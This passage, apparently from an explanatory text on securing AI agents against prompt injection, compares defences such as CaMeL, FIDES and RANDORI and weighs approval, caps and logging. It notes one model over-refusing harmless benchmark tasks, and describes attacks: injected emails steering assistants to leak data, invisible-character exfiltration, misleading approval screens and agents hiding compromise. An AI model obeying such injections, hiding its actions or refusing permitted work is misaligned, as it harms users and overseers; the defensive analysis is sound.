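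Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, the benchmark from Alhindi's experiment. It contains 97 ordinary tasks for a fictional employee called Emma Johnson: 40 involving email, calendar and files, 21 in the messaging program Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking. The version used by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, also has 35 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives

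$$40 \times 14 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 949$$

attacked tasks. A typical injection pretends to be an important message from Emma and tells the assistant to do something else first, such as sending a colleague a link. Programs check whether the agent completed Emma's task and whether the attacker reached the goal.

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and public, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a design would stop an attacker who adapts to it. The share of ordinary tasks completed is more informative because it measures how much the design limits the application when nobody is attacking.

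### CaMeL's results

The figures here come from other teams' re-runs of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and gave each its own copy of CaMeL. They set no data policies, so the test covers only CaMeL's control over which actions an agent takes.

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
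|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembled an attack, which is why its totals are low. After Peters-Gill and colleagues removed refusals, Fable 5 completed 91.1% of the remaining 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

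For the two older models, CaMeL stopped nearly all of a large number of attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by about half. The choice is harder for GPT-5.5 because no attack succeeded against it even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would lower the task completion rate by 13 percentage points for no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every leading model tested. The reason to use CaMeL anyway is that its control over actions doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated the attack.

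Enforcing policies on data further reduces task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of 48 runs with policies off and 18 with them on. With policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even larger loss on an earlier version of the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup and were promoting their own system, so a well-tuned CaMeL might do better. But the loss is not unique to CaMeL, since Garby and colleagues cite a test on the Slack tasks in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21, and another design, TypeGuard, fell from 15 to 8 when its developers switched on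 policies.

### Why tasks fail

Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests came from committing to a program too early. Sometimes an agent learns only from reading a result that it needs another step. An ordinary agent can add that step, but CaMeL can't. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, and the program continued without accounting for the change.

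In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent has yet to read. By their percentages, it does in about 20 of the 97 tasks, including 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. In several banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says.

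An email assistant may therefore lose less than AgentDojo's overall scores suggest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such an assistant's actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, since it shouldn't take new instructions from Alice's mail.

### Letting the planner learn a little

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues, makes some of these tasks possible again. Its planner works one step at a time, and software hides untrusted results from it, as in the dual LLM pattern. The planner can open a hidden result, but this marks its context as untrusted, and policies then block most consequential actions.

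The planner can also send the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. Suppose Alice wants an appointment created if any of her last three emails contains a meeting request. The planner receives only "yes" or "no" from the quarantined model. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without processing their contents. An attacker can still cause a false appointment, but can't send the planner an instruction through a yes-or-no answer.

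With GPT-4o, an older model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent without policies and none against FIDES with policies on. FIDES also completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. On the Slack tasks, the basic agent completed 93.3% without policies and 20.0% with them, while FIDES completed 47.6% with them.

Kolluri and colleagues improved on this with PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and can look for a route that satisfies them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. With GPT-5, they measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking a person for approval:

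| Agent | Completed without approval | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they compared protected agents with unprotected ones that could pay and delete without asking, although many real agents ask permission first. PRUDENTIA gets more done on its own than an agent that keeps asking. This is a good argument for companies that already require approval, if injection is their only reason for requiring it. Approval can also catch the model's own mistakes, which Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge PRUDENTIA's policies don't detect.

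### Practising before the real run

Garby and colleagues built RANDORI, an agent that first tests its program in a simulated environment. If the program fails, the planner can use the error to try again without being exposed to any real untrusted text. The agent then runs the finished program on the real data. The planner can also allow a particular use of untrusted data in advance, such as paying a friend with the account details on the friend's website.

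On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 runs with its policies on, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its own policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The evidence that RANDORI completes more tasks is still thin because it comes from only 16 different tasks. RANDORI also has machine-checked proofs for its interpreter, an advantage over CaMeL, whose interpreter has no such proofs and was found by Garby and colleagues to have flaws.

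In one case, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text removed its untrusted label. CaMeL can also miss a leak that depends on code not running. Suppose a program starts with a public note set to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if Alice's balance is low. If her balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never labels the note as secret. If the program then sends an email only when the note is "rich", the recipient learns something about her balance. An attacker who can't influence the program can't plant this leak, but the example shows how hard it is to track information correctly.

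### Several agents and saved data

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator handled this text as data, but the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted instructions and wrote a program that also emailed the attacker.

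The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, separates the request from the data. The coordinator writes "send the provided content to the recipient" and passes the summary as a hidden value, and the interpreter rejects any request that contains tool results. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of tasks with multi-CaMeL, compared with 73.2% with separate copies of CaMeL, while Fable 5's score barely changed.

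Untrusted text can also return in a later session, as with the poisoned note about Alice's contracts. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach to agents that keep data between requests. Saved data keeps its labels, and the planner can use it in a new program without reading it.

### Speed and price

These designs are slower than an ordinary agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took between ten and a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. The paper's own defence took about 32 to 41 seconds per task, roughly three times as long as no defence, so CaMeL would have taken between about two minutes and more than twenty. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, and attributes this to the long programs CaMeL writes. Both papers promote faster alternatives. A wait of several minutes would matter much more to someone using a chatbot than to a company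 processing invoices overnight.

The price increases less. Model providers usually charge by the token, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that an office task on the same model costs 1.0 cent with a basic agent that has labels and policies, 1.7 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with PRUDENTIA. A user with a hundred such tasks a day would pay $3.90 with PRUDENTIA instead of $1.00 with the basic agent. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

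Planning everything at once can save money on long tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both approaches to agents that click and type on a screen. The version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

### What "provable" covers

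CaMeL mainly guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the program, provided the user's request is trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial request as a gap, since the user might paste hostile text into it. If the developer also sets policies and the data is labeled correctly, the interpreter controls where data can go. Even with both protections, the untrusted text may still contain false information.

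In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an agent summarises three emails and sends the summary to a coworker. One of the emails could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. The agent would still take the right actions in the right order, so the software would have nothing to block. A summary that left out a patient's penicillin allergy would get through too. Costa and colleagues excluded such cases when they counted successful attacks, so FIDES's score of zero doesn't cover them.

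Untrusted text can also choose between actions already in the program. If a program accepts invitations from customers and declines all others, a stranger can pretend to be a customer. The guarantee therefore protects less when the program contains more actions. Garby and colleagues saw an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without policies on a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could use all of them.

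In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. As with the forged approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example, there was no hidden command that a better design could isolate, because the user had asked the agent to trust the file. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers reported the same kind of failure and placed it outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

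### The case for narrow agents

These designs make agents less flexible, and flexibility is why people want them. An assistant that has to plan everything before it opens an email can't take on new tasks it finds there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, but that developers can secure agents built for particular applications today. They recommend building those first and combining design patterns, since no single pattern is likely to cover every threat.

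The test results partly support them. In some of the lost tasks, the user wants the agent to obey a document, so an attacker who can edit that document can choose the action. No design can keep all of that flexibility and remove the vulnerability unless it can tell which documents to obey. Other tasks fail only because the model plans badly, and better models reduce that loss. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 40 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by only 13.

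Policies are also easier to write for narrow agents. The developer of a tool that forwards invoices knows that the tool will only read files and email one department, so they can write the program by hand, fix the recipient and have the model only answer "yes" or "no" about each file. A general assistant needs policies for every tool its user might connect, and somebody has to revise them whenever the user wants something new.

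## Human approval, reversible actions and limits on amounts

Some tools have to read strangers' text, see private data and send messages in the same session. Meta's Rule of Two calls for human supervision in that case, which usually means approval. The software shows the model's proposed action to a person and carries it out only if that person confirms.

### What approval stops and what it misses

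The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser is designed to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. If Alice wanted an out-of-office reply and the screen showed a resignation letter to her chief executive, she would almost certainly refuse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect approval by a vigilant user to stop many attacks on an email assistant, including those that send a message to the wrong person or alter its text. Approval also takes Alice little effort at a desktop computer, because she asked for the message and can read it in seconds, but checking a long email through a smartwatch that reads it aloud is much harder.

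Even a vigilant user will miss data that the screen doesn't show. An injection can make the assistant encode private data in invisible characters. Alice reads three correct sentences and approves them, and the recipient's software extracts a contract price hidden in the text. A visible link can also carry private data, since a stolen account number in a web address can look like an ordinary tracking code. Fixed rules work better than human review against both methods. The mail program can strip invisible characters and remove any link that Alice didn't supply.

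Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against skipping approval for messages that stay within the organisation. Requiring approval only for external messages would still prevent leaks to outsiders, but an attacker could have the assistant ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert, and the request would come from Alice's real address.

Attackers can also get the user to take the harmful step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked coding agent that needs approval to install packages, so it adds a line of code that depends on a malicious one. When the program fails to run, the programmer may install the missing package without being asked to approve anything.

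### What the approval screen shows

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the approval request, known as "Lies-in-the-Loop". The attacker pads the request with harmless text until the dangerous part is out of view, or gets the model to write a misleading summary. The software then performs a different action from the one the user thought they were approving.

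The proposed remedy is to keep the model's wording off the screen where the user approves an action. Ordinary software reads the recipient, amount or file from the pending action and displays it in a part of the browser that web pages can't alter. Just before the action runs, the software checks that it is still the one the user approved.

An approval request can be accurate without telling the user enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about how agents handle files and links 31 of them to uninformative approval requests. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which gives the exact command but not the contents of the script the user is approving.

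### How often people say yes

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

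The August post describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

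Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic was explaining why it had made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and they may have tired faster than programmers protecting their own work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

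People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The requests were few and in plain language, which may have helped. Approval rates ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. The study didn't involve an attacker, who would try to make a harmful action look like one that people readily approve, such as the call to the airport.

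Yan also let some participants set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than participants who decided on each action individually.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing injection. In the study, 303 people did tasks with agents that the researchers had hijacked, including a mail agent that sent private information to an outsider and deleted the evidence. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

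| Warning | Noticed something, all tasks | Noticed something, mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Alert that interrupted the user at suspicious output | 25.0% | 15% |

A constant reminder beside each answer was in between, at 20.0% across all tasks. The alert did little for the mail agent, which Li and colleagues attribute to the effort of checking whether an email is genuine. They also found that people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. The study measured whether people noticed an attack, so it doesn't show how many would have refused a request to send the email.

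Fatigue may also build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their first tenth of reviews to their last. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better code could explain some of this.

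Many users stop reading approval requests. In a small survey in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A developer who relies on approval has to assume that users will turn it off if they can.

### Asking less often

An obvious way to reduce approval requests is to ask only about actions that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, because nobody checks what happens inside it.

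The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an injection could make it skip approval.

Another option is to ask users to approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users must reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, but that still means they read it.

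An automatic check like auto mode avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it is a language model and makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It therefore makes harm less likely without reducing the maximum possible harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

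### Drafts, delays and undo

An assistant that can save drafts but not send them needs no approval screen. Alice opens the draft in her mail program, edits it and sends it herself. A draft she never opens does no harm. She may still overlook a false sentence in one she sends, but she is more likely to read text she is about to send under her own name than a permission prompt.

With delayed sending, the mail program keeps each message in the outbox for, say, ten minutes. This helps only if a person or program checks the outbox during that time. Alice won't check it at three in the morning, but a simple program can stop the queue if it contains forty messages when she normally sends three. Payments can be delayed in the same way. The bank could hold a payment to a new payee for a day and notify Alice by text message.

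Deletion is easier to make safe, because the assistant's "delete" command can move a message to a folder that the assistant has no permission to empty. If an email contains an injected instruction to delete it, Alice can still find it there. Version control similarly protects programmers' work by storing earlier versions of their files. For this reason, auto mode lets Claude edit files within a project without a check.

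Undo and backups work only if someone discovers the damage in time. If the system keeps old versions for *R* days and someone notices after *D* days, recovery requires

$$D < R$$

Backups kept for thirty days won't restore a supplier's correct account number if nobody notices the change for six weeks. The agent's credentials also must not give access to the backups.

Users can't count on the agent to report the damage. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed the compromise in its final response.

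### What nobody can undo

Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone, because restoring Alice's mailbox doesn't remove an attacker's copy of her archive. She can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but she can't do that with a medical letter or the price in a contract. Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10, giving 0 to overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to leaking a company's entire source code. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

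People can also act on a false message in ways that can't be undone. A hospital can put the penicillin allergy back into a summary, but the correction doesn't help a patient who has already taken the drug.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action, and add stronger warnings or a second confirmation when the user couldn't. Alice's assistant would then file a message in a folder without asking, but show her a clear request before sending an attachment to someone new.

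### Caps on money and records

A cap limits the damage even if nobody is paying attention. If software allows payments of at most *C* a day and someone notices a theft after *D* days, the loss is at most

$$C \times D$$

If Alice caps payments at €100 a day and checks her bank statement weekly, she can lose up to €700 between checks. A limit of €100 per payment would protect her less, because an attacker could make a thousand payments. The daily total also has to carry over between sessions, or the attacker could reset it by starting a new session.

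One injection can affect many users, so the company also needs a limit across all customers. Ten thousand customers with Alice's limits could lose €7 million in a week. A combined limit of €50,000 a day on payments to new payees would reduce that to €350,000 if all the stolen money went to new payees, but it might also delay some genuine payments on a busy day.

Caps on reading are less effective. An assistant that can open 50 messages a day would take 400 days to copy an archive of 20,000, so the cap is useful against bulk theft, such as copying a customer database. But it is nearly useless against an attacker who can search the archive for a particular document. Fifty well-chosen messages might include every valuable contract, and a single password-reset email is enough to take over an account.

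### Logs that reveal failed attempts

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early.

How much this helps depends on how many failures leave a trace. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure triggers an alarm with probability *d*. If attempts are independent and the operator shuts out the attacker at the first alarm, the chance that the attacker succeeds first is

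$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

With *p* at 0.5% and *d* at 5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before an alarm is about 9%. If only 0.5% of failures trigger an alarm, that chance rises to about 50%. Without alarms, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

A low *d* is quite plausible, because a model that ignores an injection makes no failed call. The formula also doesn't apply to attackers who practise on their own copy of a product. Logging is therefore most useful for a tool that outsiders can't buy or install.

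The log also has to be protected from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### When approval lowers the maximum harm

Approval lowers the maximum harm only if the attacker can't influence it. Ordinary software has to build the approval request from the real action, and the person needs an independent way to judge it. Suppose Alice's assistant asks her to approve a new payee twice a month, and each time she telephones the supplier on a number she already had. A hijacked assistant can't add a false payee without her finding out on that call. Comparing the request with the invoice wouldn't be enough, because the attacker may have supplied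 the details in both.

An operator can test whether reviewers are checking the proposals they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes planting harmless but incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking the planted ones before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

If reviewers catch only some of the planted proposals, approval reduces the expected number of incidents but not the maximum harm. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, people would stop 136 of 1,000 dangerous commands. For the 864 they approved, approval would mainly create a record that the user agreed, which could help the developer in a dispute over blame.

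## Weighing the benefit against the harm

Approval screens, spending caps and quarantined models make a tool safer, but they cost money or make it less useful, and some risk remains. The developer still has to decide whether the tool is worth deploying. One rule is to compare its benefit with the harm expected in an average year, and another is to set a limit on the worst possible harm, however unlikely. It also makes sense to check whether a person or ordinary software could do the task with less risk.

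### Expected harm

Let *B* be the tool's yearly benefit, *N* the number of injections it reads in a year, *p* the share of those that succeed, and *H̄* the average harm from one success. (The bar distinguishes it from *H*(*P*), the maximum harm.) The tool is worth deploying on average if

$$B > N \times p \times \bar{H}$$

The right-hand side is the expected harm in a year. Security departments have long made the same calculation for burglaries and computer failures. The benefit has to be net of all the tool's other costs, including the model provider's charges, the safeguards and the time people spend checking the output. The harm should include the cost of investigating and cleaning up as well as whatever the attacker took.

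This is enough to accept or reject a single design. To choose between several, the developer can subtract each design's expected harm from its benefit and pick the one with the highest result. Not building the tool is also an option, with a value of zero.

### A limit on the worst case

In this calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £100 million counts the same as a certain loss of £100,000. A company with £5 million in the bank could pay the £100,000, but the £100 million would bankrupt it, and savings planned for later years wouldn't help. It therefore needs a second rule, which is not to deploy a tool whose maximum harm is more than it could bear, whatever *p* is. If *L* is the largest bearable loss, the tool has to satisfy

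$$H(P) \le L$$

Each organisation has to choose *L* for itself. NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk tolerance in its AI Risk Management Framework as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, but doesn't prescribe how much risk to accept. David C of the NCSC applies the idea to prompt injection, advising that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

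Ignoring *p* is reasonable when a company can't put a reliable ceiling on it, because the company shouldn't stake its survival on a low estimate. People accept a tiny chance of a terrible outcome when they drive, but the risk of driving is known from millions of journeys, and hardly anyone on the road is trying to cause a crash. With injection, *p* can be above zero even after a perfect test result, and attackers look for whatever the tests missed. The company can often satisfy the second rule without estimating *p*, by removing a privilege or adding a cap.

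The rule works less well for a hospital. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, and no hospital considers any number of deaths bearable. A hospital that applied the rule literally would have to reject summaries and most of what its doctors do. It needs to ask instead whether patients are safer with summaries than without them.

### What else could do the task

Without the summary, the doctor has a thick file and a few minutes to read it. Suppose doctors who skim the file miss one allergy in 500, while doctors who use the summary miss one in 5,000, including any that an attacker removed. Refusing to use the summary would then harm more patients than injection does. NIST says that AI systems meant to assist or replace people need some such baseline, but warns that it is hard to establish because AI systems do tasks differently than people do. The hospital would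 have to measure how often its doctors miss things now, which it may never have done.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also compares agents with people, using the example of a customer support employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and the employer knows some of the lies will work, so its software limits how much the employee can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the agent's position should work under, and applying the same ones to the agent. This is a good starting point, but an agent may need tighter limits than a person because all copies of a model share the same weaknesses.

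Ordinary software is sometimes good enough, as it was for reading suppliers' emails in Alhindi's invoice team. The task may also not be worth doing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, in their joint guidance of May 2026, tell organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before automating them with agents. Stopping a weekly report that nobody reads saves more than having an agent write it, and it avoids the risk of prompt injection.

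### An invented example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with 1,000 staff is choosing between two email assistants. The limited version only summarises mail. It saves £550,000 a year, and each successful injection costs £2,000, mostly in staff time sorting out the confusion. The broad version also sends replies. It saves £800,000 a year, but each successful injection costs £250,000 because the attacker can send out contracts and write to customers in an employee's name.

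The £550,000 comes to £550 per employee. At £25 an hour, that is 22 hours a year, or about six minutes per working day. Sending replies saves each employee another ten hours a year.

Suppose that either version would read 2,000 injections a year and that 0.2% would succeed, which is four a year.

| | Limited version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | £550,000 | £800,000 |
| Average harm per success | £2,000 | £250,000 |
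| Expected harm at *p* = 0.2% | £8,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Net value at *p* = 0.2% | £542,000 | −£200,000 |
| Expected harm at *p* = 0.02% | £800 | £100,000 |
| Net value at *p* = 0.02% | £549,200 | £700,000 |

At 0.2%, the company should choose the limited version. The broad one would be worse than having no assistant. At 0.02%, the broad version is better by about £150,000, unless one disaster would be more than the company could bear. The two are equal when

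$$p = \frac{800{,}000 - 550{,}000}{2{,}000 \times (250{,}000 - 2{,}000)} \approx 0.05\%$$

This corresponds to about one success a year. The ability to send replies adds £250,000 to the annual benefit and £248,000 to the cost of each success, so it pays for itself only if there is less than about one success a year. The company may find it easier to estimate how often it expects a success than to estimate *N* and *p* separately.

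In the tests described earlier, a single attempt against Anthropic's recent models succeeded 0.1% to 0.4% of the time. Those rates are all above 0.05%, although a real mailbox might receive cruder attacks than the tests used.

### Where the attacks go

The example assumes that both versions attract the same number of attacks, which is unlikely. Google says attackers tend to weigh the resources an attack needs against what they could gain, and AI systems are becoming more valuable targets as they become more capable. OpenAI says much the same about its own browser agent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who consider a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, and a high-impact target if it can send email or make payments.

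At a *p* of 0.02%, the broad version loses its advantage once it attracts about 5,000 attacks a year, even if the limited version still attracts 2,000. Attackers who learn that a company's assistant sends replies could easily make those 3,000 or so extra attacks, because email costs almost nothing to send.

*N* is also likely to grow. Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers filtered pages for typical phrases, used Google's Gemini model to pick out the real attempts, and had people check the results. Most of the real attempts were pranks, instructions on how to summarise the page, attempts to promote a business or ways to keep AI agents off a site. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete all the files on the user's machine. The number in the malicious category rose by 32% between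 November 2025 and February 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, it would triple in a year, and 2,000 attacks would become about 6,000. But that projection rests on only three months of data, and the archive doesn't cover email or most social media, so it can't provide an *N* for this company's inboxes.

Records of past incidents don't provide one either. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported on the security project OWASP's latest list of the top ten security risks for language-model applications. Practitioners ranked injection first for the third year in a row, but OWASP said it wouldn't make the list if recorded incidents alone decided the ranking. According to OWASP, few clean cases reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent injection.

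This is plausible, although the same reasoning could excuse almost any prediction of danger that hasn't come true. The public evidence doesn't show whether OWASP is right or practitioners are simply too worried. If OWASP is right, the low count comes from companies that already have safeguards, so it can't justify leaving them out. If practitioners are too worried, the true *N* × *p* might be well below one a year, and the broad version would be the better choice.

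### When one email reaches everyone

An average *p* of 0.2% can include a few injections that work very often. OpenAI describes one that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It said the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, it worked 50% of the time on ChatGPT when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails.

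If an attacker sent an email that effective to all 1,000 staff, about 500 of the attacks would succeed. The company would lose £1 million with the limited version, nearly two years' savings, and £125 million with the broad version. Some of those losses would overlap, since an attacker gains little by stealing the same contract twice, but even a tenth of the £125 million could bankrupt the company. Forcepoint's researchers found the same injection templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools, so the company should expect attacks in bulk.

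Before choosing either version, the company should therefore work out how much harm one injection would do if it succeeded against everyone on the same morning, and compare that with *L*. A company-wide limit on outgoing messages would help the broad version more than a slightly better model would.

### What the average leaves out

The £250,000 figure is an average. Perhaps 99 successes in 100 cost £50,000 and the other costs £20 million because the attacker finds the documents for a merger. At a *p* of 0.02%, the company would expect 0.4 successes a year, so it would have about a 0.4% chance of the £20 million loss each year and about a 4% chance over ten years. The average net value would still be £700,000 a year. A large bank might accept this risk, but a company that would close after losing £20 million should not. Such a company is unlikely to see the risk in its own records, since it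 would most likely go ten years without that loss.

The company's calculation also leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. An attacker who controls the broad version can send customers a false invoice from an address they trust. If each success cost outsiders another £100,000, the value of *p* at which the two versions are equal would fall from 0.05% to about 0.036%. The next section considers whether those customers agreed to take the risk.

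The benefit is uncertain too. If staff spend two of their six saved minutes checking the summaries, the £550,000 benefit falls by a third. Models also make mistakes without being attacked, and Coker notes that OWASP counts misinformation among the top threats by number of recorded incidents. But even if the limited version's benefit were half as large and ten times as many injections succeeded, it would still be worth £195,000 a year. The broad version is more sensitive to error, and small changes in *N*, *p* or *H̄* can turn its gain into a loss.

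### Waiting for a solution

People who disagree about whether to deploy these tools often disagree about the terms in the two rules. Kai Greshake, whose team had shown that hidden text on a web page could take over Bing Chat, took the strictest position in March 2023, writing in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that language models "are unsafe until we can mitigate injections" and that nobody knew how to do that.

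The argument for delay is strongest under the worst-case rule. Greshake's team had demonstrated injections that stayed in an assistant's memory, fetched new instructions from a page the attacker controlled and copied themselves through any channel the assistant could use. An email assistant could pass such an injection to all of its user's contacts, whose own assistants might pass it on again. A company therefore could not estimate the maximum harm by looking only at its own systems. Greshake also pointed out that very few people depended on the technology yet, so society would have given up little by delaying.

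Waiting for a solution to prompt injection costs more now, and there still isn't one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, concludes that studies of defences show partial risk reduction but no general solution. The company in the example would give up £542,000 every year, possibly forever, to avoid an expected £8,000 of harm. Greshake's rule also doesn't distinguish between tools. A summariser that can't send anything can't forward an injection to anyone's contacts. But the argument about self-copying attacks still holds for assistants that read strangers' mail and send mail freely. It is a good reason not to give a million people such an assistant just because the average user would gain from it.

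### Low-risk tasks only

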